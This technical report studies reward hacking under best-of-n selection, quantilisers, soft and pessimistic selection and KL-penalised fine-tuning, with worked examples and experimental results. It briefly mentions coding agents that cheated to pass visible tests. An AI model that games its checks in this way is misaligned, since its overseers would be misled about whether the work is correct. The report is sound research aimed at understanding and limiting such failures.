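| n | KL divergence of best-of-n (nats) | Cap on density ratio | Best-of-n | Quantiliser, q = 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 4 | 80.0 | 87.5 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 100 | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1,000 | 99.90 | 99.95 |

The quantiliser does better because, when n is large, best-of-n has a 37% chance of drawing no sample from the top 1/n. The table also shows that KL divergence is a poor guide to the worst case, since going from 100 to 1,000 samples adds only 2.3 nats but allows ten times as much hidden harm.

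Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If the reference policy is a fair coin and the proxy prefers heads, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.91 at n = 1,000. The formula is accurate when the samples are unlikely to include the same output twice, as with long answers, but it can be far too high for one-word answers.

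### When more samples lower true reward

The cost bound limits the harm that extra samples can do, but whether they help depends on how true reward varies along the proxy's ranking. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of outputs at percentile u of that ranking. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the expected true reward of best-of-n is the average of Q(u) weighted by n × uⁿ⁻¹. At n = 64, 47% of the chosen outputs come from the top 1% of the ranking, so a reward model that ranks most pairs of outputs correctly can still choose badly if its errors are concentrated there.

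As n grows, expected true reward approaches the value of Q at the very top of the ranking. If some moderate n gives a higher expected true reward than this limit, reward hacking is inevitable, because expected true reward must eventually fall towards the limit as n increases.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) present a theorem that expected true reward under best-of-n has at most one turning point as n increases. They state it for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but it does not hold for all such rewards. Suppose true reward is 1 for outputs between the 50th and 90th percentiles by proxy reward and for those above the 99.9th, and 0 for all others. Its expected value is 0.40 at n = 1, 0.60 at n = 4, 0.10 at n = 100 and almost 1 at n = 10,000, so it has two turning points.

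Gui and colleagues later proved that, as n increases, expected true reward never has more turning points than Q does. If Q rises to a single peak partway up the ranking and then falls from there to the top, expected true reward peaks at a finite n, which may be n = 1.

A flaw at the top of the ranking can stay hidden until n is large. If it affects only the top fraction δ of outputs, it can change expected true reward by at most nδ times the reward's range. A flaw in the top one in 100,000 outputs can therefore change it by at most 0.1% of that range at n = 100, but could determine nearly every choice at n = 1,000,000. So a developer who sees true reward still rising at the largest n tested cannot conclude that a larger n is safe.

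Gui and colleagues looked for such flaws in 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 responses to each prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all involving writing code, responses in the top eighth of the ranking were correct less often than average. One model did best at n = 2 and had lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by n = 32, and three others made results worse as soon as n exceeded 1. The team then chose a cap on n using half of the data and tested it on the other half. Compared with always using 32 samples, the cap raised accuracy by 9.2 points in those six combinations but by only 0.9 points over all 65.

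### Temperature, Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

A developer can also weaken selection without drawing fewer samples. In soft best-of-n, which Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, the system draws n outputs and then picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(score/T). The temperature T sets how strongly the scores count. For three outputs with scores of 0, 1 and 2, the probabilities are:

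| Temperature T | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.03% | 1.8% | 98.2% |
| 1 | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| 4 | 25% | 33% | 42% |

This is ordinary best-of-n at a temperature near zero and the reference policy at a very high temperature. The density ratio still cannot exceed n, since the system can only return an output it has drawn.

If the temperature T stays fixed while n grows, soft best-of-n approaches the policy that earns the most proxy reward for its KL divergence. Lower temperatures need many more samples to get close to that policy. For scores between 0 and 1, Verdun and colleagues guarantee a gap of at most 0.014 nats with 100 samples at T = 0.5. The same guarantee requires about 400,000 samples at T = 0.1.

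Khalaf and colleagues proposed Best-of-Poisson, which has one setting, μ, instead of soft best-of-n's two, n and T. The system draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs best-of-n with that many samples. Mixing small and large values of n brings the result close to the same KL-optimal policy. If proxy rewards are uniformly distributed, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher than the optimal policy's at equal proxy reward. The density ratio is at most μ + 1, which is also the average number of samples.

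None of these methods determines how strong the selection should be. For that, Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm called HedgeTune. It requires a set of outputs that each have two scores, one from the proxy and one from a trusted measure of true reward, such as an expensive AI judge. It works as follows:

1. Convert the proxy scores to percentiles, which gives an estimate of Q.
2. Calculate how expected true reward would change if selection became slightly stronger. For best-of-n, a small increase in n moves probability from outputs below the percentile e^(−1/n) to those above it. At n = 100, the dividing line is the 99th percentile.
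3. Search for the setting at which this change is zero. For soft best-of-n, it is the temperature at which proxy percentile and true reward are uncorrelated among the outputs that the system selects.

The trusted scores have to cover the top of the ranking, because a sample of 1,000 outputs contains only about one from the top 0.1% and so gives almost no information about whether n = 1,000 is safe. The search also assumes a single turning point, and if there are several, it may find the wrong one.

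Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy exact except at the top of its ranking, where they reversed its relation to true reward. With the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-n at a tuned temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50 onwards. They also trained small proxies on a larger model's preferences, as Gao and colleagues had done. When true reward rose and then fell, a tuned temperature kept it at its peak. When the proxy was wrong from the start, the reference policy did best. They used the true reward to find these settings, so the results show how much a developer could gain with trusted scores but leave open whether the peak can be found without them.

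Soft selection may be no better than a well-chosen n. In the six bad combinations that Gui and colleagues found, a soft rank-based rule also raised accuracy by 9.2 points over best-of-32.

### Why coverage limits what selection can achieve

Even with the best setting, selection cannot find good outputs that the reference policy almost never produces. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analysed this limit in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* by comparing the chosen outputs with those of a better policy that the developer wants to match. They measure coverage with C, the density ratio of the better policy to the reference policy, averaged over the better policy's outputs, so a large C means poor coverage.

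Suppose the reference policy answers a question correctly 2% of the time, and the better policy gives only those correct answers, in the same proportions. Each correct answer is then 50 times as likely as under the reference policy, so C = 50. Poor coverage causes two problems:

- **Finding a good answer.** Fifty samples have only a 64% chance of including a correct answer, and it takes about 150 to reach 95%.
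- **Recognising it.** Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the proxy's typical (root-mean-square) error on reference outputs is ε = 0.05. If all of that error falls on the rare correct answers, the typical error on them is √50 × 0.05, or about 0.35.

Drawing more samples solves the first problem but not the second. Huang and colleagues proved that every selection method has cases where it falls short of the better policy by at least a quarter of √C × ε, which is about 0.09 in this example. A developer can reduce this shortfall only by using a more accurate proxy or a better reference policy.

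Best-of-n can do worse than this limit. Because its density ratio can reach n, the typical proxy error on the outputs it selects can reach √n × ε. So n must be large enough to find good answers but small enough to limit this error. With the best compromise, the guaranteed shortfall shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), whereas the ideal shrinks in proportion to ε. If ε is 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. For any choice of n, there is a case in which best-of-n does roughly this badly.

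The problem disappears if the better policy's density ratio is never much higher than its average, as in the example above, where the ratio is 50 for every correct answer. In such cases, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to ideal.

### Separating caution from the number of samples

To do better in the other cases, Huang and colleagues penalise the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (density ratio − 1)² under the reference policy. Squaring makes large ratios count heavily. For the coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the density ratios are 1.8 and 0.2, so the chi-squared divergence from a fair coin is 0.64. Mroueh's *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound which implies that the chi-squared divergence for best-of-n is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. At n = 1,000, this limit is about 499, compared with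 a KL divergence of 5.91.

Chi-squared divergence is useful here because it limits how far the proxy can mislead. If the proxy's root-mean-square error on reference outputs is ε, then

average error under the new policy ≤ ε × √(1 + chi-squared divergence).

With ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.08 for best-of-4 and 0.35 for best-of-100. For best-of-1,000 it is above 1, so it gives no protection if rewards range from 0 to 1.

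Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, targets the policy that maximises proxy reward minus κ times half the chi-squared divergence, where κ sets the degree of caution. That policy's density ratio is zero for outputs below a threshold score and rises linearly with score above it. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and κ = 0.02, the threshold is 0.8 and the ratio reaches 10 at a score of 1.

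The algorithm draws n samples and uses their scores to estimate the threshold. It then considers the samples in turn, accepting each with a probability proportional to its intended density ratio, and stops at the first acceptance. More samples bring the result closer to the intended policy but do not change that policy. In the example, the density ratio is capped at about 10 whether n is 100 or 100,000. With best-of-n, by contrast, drawing more samples also strengthens the optimisation.

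Huang and colleagues proved that this method matches the ideal shortfall, up to a constant factor, when κ = ε/√C. Calculating that value requires the proxy's error, ε, and the reference policy's coverage, C, and developers usually know neither.

The experiments covered school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics and science questions, with up to 8,192 samples. On GSM8K, best-of-8,192 with a weak reward model lowered the language model Phi-3-Mini's accuracy by 5.6%, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%, about the size of the margin of error. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism by 12.4%. The comparison favours InferenceTimePessimism because the team tuned κ but left n at its maximum.

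In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) question whether the weakness of best-of-n matters in practice. They measure success by win rate, which is how often a chosen output beats one from the reference policy. Developers often evaluate language models this way. A few outputs with very high true reward can dominate an average but hardly affect the win rate. On this measure, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the chi-squared method can be much worse.

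Too large an n still causes reward hacking on their measure. To address this, they draw n samples and choose at random among the best 1/M, which is a quantiliser with q = 1/M. With 1,000 samples and M = 10, the system picks one of the top 100. Their guarantee does not weaken as n grows, but the developer still has to choose M. The guarantee allows a loss proportional to M times the proxy's error rate on pairs of reference outputs, so a less accurate proxy calls for a smaller M.

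### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Limits on the density ratio apply equally to all departures from the reference policy, including improvements. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider the chi-squared method too conservative for this reason. They instead subtract a penalty from the scores of individual answers that are probably unlike those on which the reward model is reliable. To identify these answers, they trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers, and they look for new answers on which its predictions are poor.

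The team tested this "caution" method with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and up to 512 samples per question. They trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K training questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
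| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline in accuracy and raised the peak. The weight on the penalty made little difference once it was large enough. With weights running from 0 (reward model alone) to 1 (caution alone), accuracy at n = 512 was 72.5% at a weight of 0.2, 80.2% at 0.6 and 81.0% at 0.8.

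On the two harder tests, the system did best when it did not use the reward model at all. A developer could not discover this from the proxy scores alone and would need some correct answers to check against. Yu and colleagues also found that caution favours answers in the format the prompt asked for, which long-winded answers often did not follow, so some of the gain may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning.

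Larger prediction networks predicted the activations better but gave lower accuracy at n = 512, apparently because they also predicted the activations on unfamiliar answers well and so failed to flag those answers.

### Soft selection for robots

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested best-of-n selection on a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. They ran ten attempts at each of 60 simulated tasks. Every five control steps, the model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A verifier simulated each sequence and scored it for safety and progress, and the robot carried out the one with the highest score.

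The team added one of three errors to the verifier's simulation: noise of about 10 centimetres in the predicted positions of objects, an arm that responded too weakly to commands, or an arm that responded too strongly. Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of attempts safely and broke a safety rule in 10.3%. Selecting from 75 candidates with a perfect verifier raised safe completions to 49.8% and reduced violations to 4.5%. Selection with the flawed verifiers helped less, with averages of 47.0% and 9.1%.

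On some tasks, sampling more candidates made results worse. In the hardest tasks near simulated human hands, where the verifier overestimated how strongly the arm would respond, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues selected these tasks because they showed the effect clearly.

Rejecting every movement predicted to be unsafe would not have solved the problem. The team applied such a filter to the same saved decisions, using noisy positions, and varied only the number of candidates. The filter let through an unsafe movement in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75. More candidates gave the verifier more chances to misclassify an unsafe movement as safe.

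The team then tried soft selection among 75 candidates at four temperatures, each measured relative to the typical spread of the candidates' scores. The table gives the setting they highlighted for each error.

| Error in the verifier | Always the top score: safe completion, violations | Soft selection: safe completion, violations | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7%, 7.8% | 53.0%, 5.2% | 0.0625 |
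| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8%, 9.5% | 52.2%, 7.2% | 0.125 |
| Noisy object positions | 44.5%, 9.8% | 45.8%, 8.2% | 0.5 |

The improvements are modest. Each figure comes from 600 attempts, so a difference of four points could be due to chance. The team also compared the temperatures on the same tasks it used to report the results. At a temperature of 2, selection was so soft that most of the gain over the unassisted robot disappeared. No single temperature gave both the most safe completions and the fewest violations for every kind of error.

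Khattar and colleagues also adjusted the relative weights of the safety and progress scores, using a perfect simulator as the trusted measure. The idea came from *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), which reports that calibrating the weights of several reward models reduced reward hacking in mathematics and in questions about images. On 57 tasks held out from the calibration, the new weights slightly improved both safety and completion when the verifier's arm responded too strongly, but made both worse when it responded too weakly.

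## How a KL penalty limits fine-tuning

When developers fine-tune a policy instead of selecting among its outputs, they usually limit the change with a KL penalty.

### The objective and its solution

Write π(y) for the probability that the new policy gives to output y, π_ref(y) for its reference probability and r(y) for its proxy reward. Training looks for the policy that maximises

average proxy reward − β × KL(π, π_ref).

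The coefficient β is the price of each nat of divergence, in units of proxy reward. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

To prove this, take logarithms and rearrange the formula to get r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. After substituting this into the objective, the reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

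objective = β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence in the second is zero only when π = π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for agents, where y is a whole sequence of steps. Soft best-of-n approaches the same policy as n grows, with its temperature T in place of β.

Suppose there are three possible outputs. An ordinary one has a reference probability of 0.9 and a proxy reward of 0, a better one has a probability of 0.099 and a reward of 1, and an exploit has a probability of 0.001 and a reward of 5.

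| β | Ordinary | Better | Exploit | KL divergence (nats) | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 83.7% | 15.2% | 1.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 68.3% | 20.4% | 11.3% | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| 0.7 | 34.9% | 16.0% | 49.1% | 2.79 | 2.61 |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 3.1% | 93.1% | 6.21 | 4.69 |

If the exploit's true reward is 0 and the other two scores are correct, average true reward equals the probability of the better output. As β decreases, this average rises from 0.10 to about 0.21 near β = 0.9, then falls to 0.03 at β = 0.5, while proxy reward keeps rising.

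The exploit becomes more likely than the ordinary output when exp(5/β) exceeds 900, which means β is below 5/ln 900, or about 0.74. In general, the critical value of β is the gap in proxy reward divided by the logarithm of how many times rarer the exploit is. Doubling the reward gap doubles the critical value, while making the exploit a thousand times rarer only roughly halves it in this example. To set β this way, a developer would need to know roughly how much the proxy overrates its worst exploit and how rare that exploit is.

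Only the ratio r/β matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. For this reason, Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's outputs. A value of β from another project is of little use unless the two reward models have similar scales.

If all proxy rewards lie within a range of width R, the penalty also caps the density ratio at exp(R/β). Taylor's bound on hidden costs then applies with exp(R/β) in place of 1/q. In the example, the cap is 148 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.5.

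### The penalty as a Bayesian update

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the solution π* as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood.

For example, let the proxy reward be the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive. Suppose the reference policy writes text A 60% of the time and text B 40% of the time, and the texts' chances of being inoffensive are 90% and 30%. At β = 1, the weights are 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so A's share rises to 82%. The resulting policy is the reference policy conditioned on the text being inoffensive. At β = 0.5, the formula squares the chances and A's share becomes 93%, as if two independent checks had passed the text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise describes a strong penalty as a modest update.

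Korbak and colleagues use this interpretation to explain why the penalty preserves variety. Without the penalty, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring output, even if the reward perfectly measures what people want. The penalty makes the target a full distribution over outputs instead.

A very small KL coefficient β may still cause a policy to lose its variety in practice. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards of 1 for valid outputs and 0 for the rest. As β approaches zero, the ideal policy becomes the reference policy restricted to valid outputs, but a real network may be unable to represent it. Suppose the network can represent only two policies. One is varied, 95% valid and 1 nat from the reference, while the other always gives the same valid answer and is 8 nats away. The repetitive policy has the higher penalised reward once β falls below 0.05/7,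 or about 0.007.

The Bayesian interpretation also assumes that the proxy reward is sound evidence. At β = 1, the exploit's score of 5 counts as evidence about 148 times as strong as the ordinary output's score of 0, whether or not the exploit deserves the higher score. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers limited guidance on choosing training settings.

### The penalty as insurance

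Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, analyse how much error in the reward the penalty protects against. They imagine an adversary who lowers the reward of each output y by an amount Δ(y), where a negative amount raises it. In this report's notation, the adversary has to satisfy

Σ π_ref(y) × exp(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1.

The adversary must therefore balance any reduction with an increase elsewhere, and can make large reductions only on outputs that are rare under the reference policy. The most damaging choice is Δ(y) = β × ln(density ratio), which reduces the reward most for outputs whose probability training has increased by the largest factor. This lowers the policy's average reward by β × KL, which is exactly the penalty. The penalised objective is therefore the lowest average reward the policy can receive under any change within the limit.

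In the example at β = 1, the adversary subtracts 4.72 from the exploit's reward and 0.72 from the better output's, and adds 0.28 to the ordinary output's. All three outputs then have a reward of 0.28, so the policy could not gain by shifting probability between them. A larger β protects against larger changes to the reward, but the policy earns less proxy reward.

Real errors need not respect the limit. A proxy that overrates the exploit by 5 and is right about everything else breaks it, since the sum comes to 1.15. Average true reward is then 0.20, below the insured 0.28. The guarantee can be extended to any pattern of errors by lowering every Δ(y) by the same constant until the sum is 1, then deducting that constant from the guarantee:

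average true reward ≥ average proxy reward − β × KL − β ln(Σ π_ref(y) × exp(Δ(y)/β)).

Here the last term is 0.14, which leaves a guarantee of 0.14. To calculate this term, a developer has to know how often the reference policy's outputs have large errors, even if those errors are very rare. If the error is heavy-tailed, the term is infinite for every β.

### Fixed coefficients, targets and budgets

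Developers can't apply the formula for π* directly, because Z is a sum over every possible response. Instead, they use reinforcement learning to move the policy towards π*. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted β times the log density ratio from the reward of each response.

The simplest choice is a fixed β, found by trial and error. For the models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), human ratings were poor at coefficients of 0 and 2 and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. But Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. In some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training to hold a target divergence:

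1. Compute the relative error, (current KL − target)/target, and limit it to between −0.2 and 0.2.
2. Multiply β by 1 + 0.1 × the error.

If the target is 8 nats and the policy is at 12, the relative error of 0.5 is clipped to 0.2 and β rises by 2%. At that rate β takes about 35 updates to double, so a policy that moves quickly can stay above the target for some time. The rule also lowers β whenever the policy is below the target, so it keeps pushing the policy away from the reference model even if all the remaining gains come from exploiting the proxy.

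A hard budget instead sets a maximum divergence. The best policy within the budget has the same form as π*, with β set so that the policy uses the whole budget. In the example, a budget of 0.49 nats gives the same policy as β = 1. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used a looser version, with an adjustable β and a rule that discarded any run ending with a divergence above 20. The paper reports from experience that larger divergences went with repetitive reward hacking.

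Some developers also update the reference policy during training. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned image generators and replaced the reference policy with the current one whenever the divergence passed a threshold, or after a maximum number of steps. This lets training continue but removes the limit on how far the policy can drift from the original. If each round ran to its optimum, k rounds at the same β would give the same policy as one round at β/k. In the three-output example, a second round at β = 1 would raise the exploit's probability from 11% to 93%.

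### How sampled estimates go wrong

Since software cannot compute the KL divergence over all possible responses, it estimates it from samples. Two estimates are common:

- **K1** is the log density ratio of the sampled output.
- **K3** adds the inverse of the density ratio to K1 and subtracts 1. It is never negative and usually less noisy.

Both estimates average to the true KL divergence, which is 0.37 nats for the coin that lands heads 90% of the time. K1 is 0.59 for heads and −1.61 for tails, while K3 is 0.14 for heads and 2.39 for tails.

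However, training depends on how fast the divergence changes as the policy changes. The policy affects the divergence through both the density ratio of each output and how often each output occurs. Putting the estimate in the loss, which training minimises directly, captures only the effect through the density ratio, while subtracting it from the reward captures only the effect through how often outputs occur.

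The table gives the average slope for the coin as the probability of heads increases. The correct value is 2.20, and a positive slope pushes the coin back towards fairness. The last column gives results from *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems.

| Estimate | Placement | Slope for the coin | Training |
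|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | 2.20 | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | 0 | Unstable for some values of β |
| K3 | Reward | −2.25 | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | Loss | 4.44 | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, the penalty has no effect on average and only adds noise. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports one such run, in which the policy drifted unchecked and the estimated divergence became negative, which a true KL divergence cannot be. With K3 in the reward, the penalty is largest when the coin lands tails, which has already become too rare, so training makes tails even rarer.

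GRPO, a popular algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, uses k3 in the loss. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that, for a single decision, this penalises the reverse divergence, which weights outputs by their probability under the reference instead of the new policy. The penalty therefore barely increases when a rare output becomes common. In the three-output example at β = 1, the paper's formula gives the exploit about 80% of the probability, compared with 11% under the intended penalty.

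The difference matters less when the policy stays close to the reference. Tang and Munos found that both versions gave a similar trade-off between reward and divergence when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. When they trained a model of that size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, starting far from its target, K3 in the loss did little to reduce the intended divergence. Shah and colleagues found that K1 in the reward gave more accurate models than K3 in the loss. They computed rewards by checking answers against known solutions, so their comparison does not show which version better protects against a flawed proxy.

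In a long response, an unusual opening may incur little penalty itself but lead to a continuation that the reference policy would almost never produce. A penalty applied to each token in the loss ignores this effect of early tokens on later ones. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for it by penalising each token according to the log density ratios of the tokens that follow.

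Shah and colleagues also warn against subtracting the penalty from the reward before GRPO standardises it. GRPO divides the differences between rewards in a group by their standard deviation. If every response to a prompt is wrong, the only differences left come from the KL penalty, and the division cancels β, so the penalty has the same strength however small β is. They avoided this in their main experiments by using an algorithm that subtracts an average reward without dividing.

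### Equally likely outputs

Even a correctly implemented penalty cannot separate good outputs from exploits that the reference policy produces equally often. He and colleagues derive this from the ratio of two outputs' probabilities under the optimal policy:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

If the reference probabilities are equal, the first factor is 1, and the outputs' relative probabilities depend only on their proxy rewards and β. An output that scores one point higher gets 73% of the pair's combined probability at β = 1 and 56% at β = 4. These shares are the same whether the extra point reflects real quality or an error in the proxy, so a larger β weakens the preference for better outputs as much as the preference for exploits.

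He et al. therefore used extra information to decide where to apply the penalty. They trained an image generator to render text legibly, and penalised only the roughly 10% of images that the proxy ranked much higher than two other reward models did. The text score reached 0.91 with this selective penalty and the moving reference policy, 0.86 with an ordinary penalty and 0.92 with no penalty. On HPSv3, a model of human preferences not used in training, the scores were 9.22, 9.89 and 8.32 respectively. Compared with the ordinary penalty, the selective penalty recovered most of the lost text accuracy but gave up some image quality. It also depends on the other reward models not sharing the proxy's errors.

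## What KL penalties do in training runs

The formula for π* describes the policy that penalised training would produce if it reached its optimum. Real runs usually stop before that, so researchers have to vary the penalty to find out what it does. It can keep the policy near behaviour on which the proxy is reliable, and it can also keep training from breaking down, for example by preserving the variety of responses that the algorithm learns from.

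### The 2022 sweep

Gao and colleagues tested the penalty as a safeguard by training a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy reward model of the same size, using PPO with several KL penalties. A penalty made gold reward level off earlier, but at any given KL divergence from the reference policy, gold reward was the same with or without a penalty. The team compared the effect to early stopping.

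The penalised policies earned more proxy reward at the same divergence, but their gold reward was not measurably higher, so the extra proxy reward was apparently all error. The team therefore set the penalty to zero in its other reinforcement learning experiments.

If this result holds generally, a developer who can measure true reward during training gains nothing from the penalty, and could stop at the best checkpoint and save the remaining computing time. The penalty is more useful to a developer who can seldom measure true reward, because under the penalty the policy settles at some distance from the reference policy instead of drifting further. But that developer has to choose β without knowing where true reward peaks.

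Gao and colleagues warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from its own recent version, which slows its divergence from the original policy even in runs without a KL penalty. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, and the team did not know why.

### Why developers dropped the penalty

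By 2025, many developers were training models on mathematics and coding problems, with a program checking the final answer or running tests. Several removed the KL penalty. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, does not include one. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) summarises the argument for removing it: a model that learns to reason at length naturally moves far from its starting point, so a penalty on distance holds back the change that developers want.

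A safeguard also seems less necessary when a program checks the answers. *Scaling Up RL* describes such rewards as free of the weaknesses of learned reward models. This is plausible for mathematics problems with known answers, but less plausible for code, because the agents in Vaid's experiments cheated to pass the tests they could see.

The developers who kept the penalty often made it very small. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used β = 0.001. The closed-form solution shows that a coefficient of that size restrains the policy very little. Suppose one kind of response earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. The table gives the probability of that kind of response under the best penalised policy.

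| β | Reference probability 1% | Reference probability one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.0003% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 0.003% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | almost 100% | 99.8% |
| 0.001 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The figures are the same whether the response is a correct solution or an exploit that the checker accepts. At β = 0.001, the best policy would produce either one almost every time, even if the reference policy produced it only once in a million attempts. The main limits on the policy in such a run are the number and size of its updates and the fact that training can only reinforce responses the policy produces. Developers who removed a penalty this small therefore lost little protection against a flawed checker.

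### A small penalty with resets

The NVIDIA team kept the penalty, with β = 0.0001. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and trained it on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic and instruction following. *Scaling Up RL* argues that the case for removing the penalty applies mainly to models with no such earlier training, since a model that already reasons coherently has more ability to lose if it drifts from its starting point.

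The main benefit they report is more varied responses. GRPO learns nothing from a prompt when all the sampled responses earn the same reward. Without a penalty or another countermeasure, the model's probabilities became concentrated on a few continuations early in training and stayed that way. The small penalty reduced this concentration, as did DAPO's change to the update rule, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster, and a bonus for variety that switched on when needed. The team used the penalty and DAPO's change together. A developer who wants only variety therefore has alternatives to a KL penalty.

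Even this small penalty became an obstacle in a long run. As the policy moved away from the reference policy, the KL term came to dominate the loss and the updates achieved less and less. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, the team reset the reference policy to a recent copy of the model and cleared the optimiser's memory of past updates. When they extended the first stage of training without a reset, scores on competitive programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset, validation scores rose again with the same settings.

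The resets do not show how much the reference policy mattered, because the team cleared the optimiser's memory at the same time and sometimes changed the training data or the reward. At one stage the model began to repeat its answers without ending its response. The KL penalty had not prevented this, so the team lowered the reward for responses that did not end properly.

The whole run took about 16,000 GPU hours, or roughly three weeks on 32 GPUs. Average scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles, but the penalty was one part of the recipe that produced these gains. A fixed reference policy also adds memory use and computation to every step, because the software has to store a second model and calculate the probability it assigns to each sampled response.

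A penalty can stabilise training without a fixed reference policy. In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) trained a small two-layer network to reverse sequences of symbols, rewarding it only if the whole sequence was right. The version of GRPO in these experiments penalised divergence from the copy of the policy that had generated the latest batch of responses. Removing this penalty raised the error rate from 14.5% to 66.6% on sequences of seven symbols, and from 27.6% to 92.5% on sequences of eight.

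Such a penalty can strongly affect whether the model learns at all, but it doesn't limit how far the policy can drift in total. As with resets, this is because the penalty is measured against a new copy of the policy in each batch.

### Why the penalty did not prevent a decline

The *ARMOR* experiments tested whether a larger β could stop a reasoning model from getting worse. Huang, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems using DAPO. Training reward rose steadily, but accuracy on problems from AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, peaked at about 37% around step 140 and then fell. The team went back to the best checkpoint, made it the reference policy and resumed training with four values of β:

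- **0.001, 0.01 and 0.1:** accuracy improved briefly and then fell, so the penalty only delayed the decline.
- **1:** accuracy stopped falling but also stopped improving.

When they used the original model as the reference policy instead, performance deteriorated rapidly.

The model overfitted, coming to rely on methods that worked on the training problems and failed on new ones. This was not reward hacking in the usual sense, because the program checked answers the same way in training and testing, and nothing suggests that the model exploited a mistake in the checks. Reward on the training problems was still an imperfect proxy for ability on new ones. But the experiment tested the penalty against overfitting, so the penalty's failure does not show how well it would work with a faulty checker.

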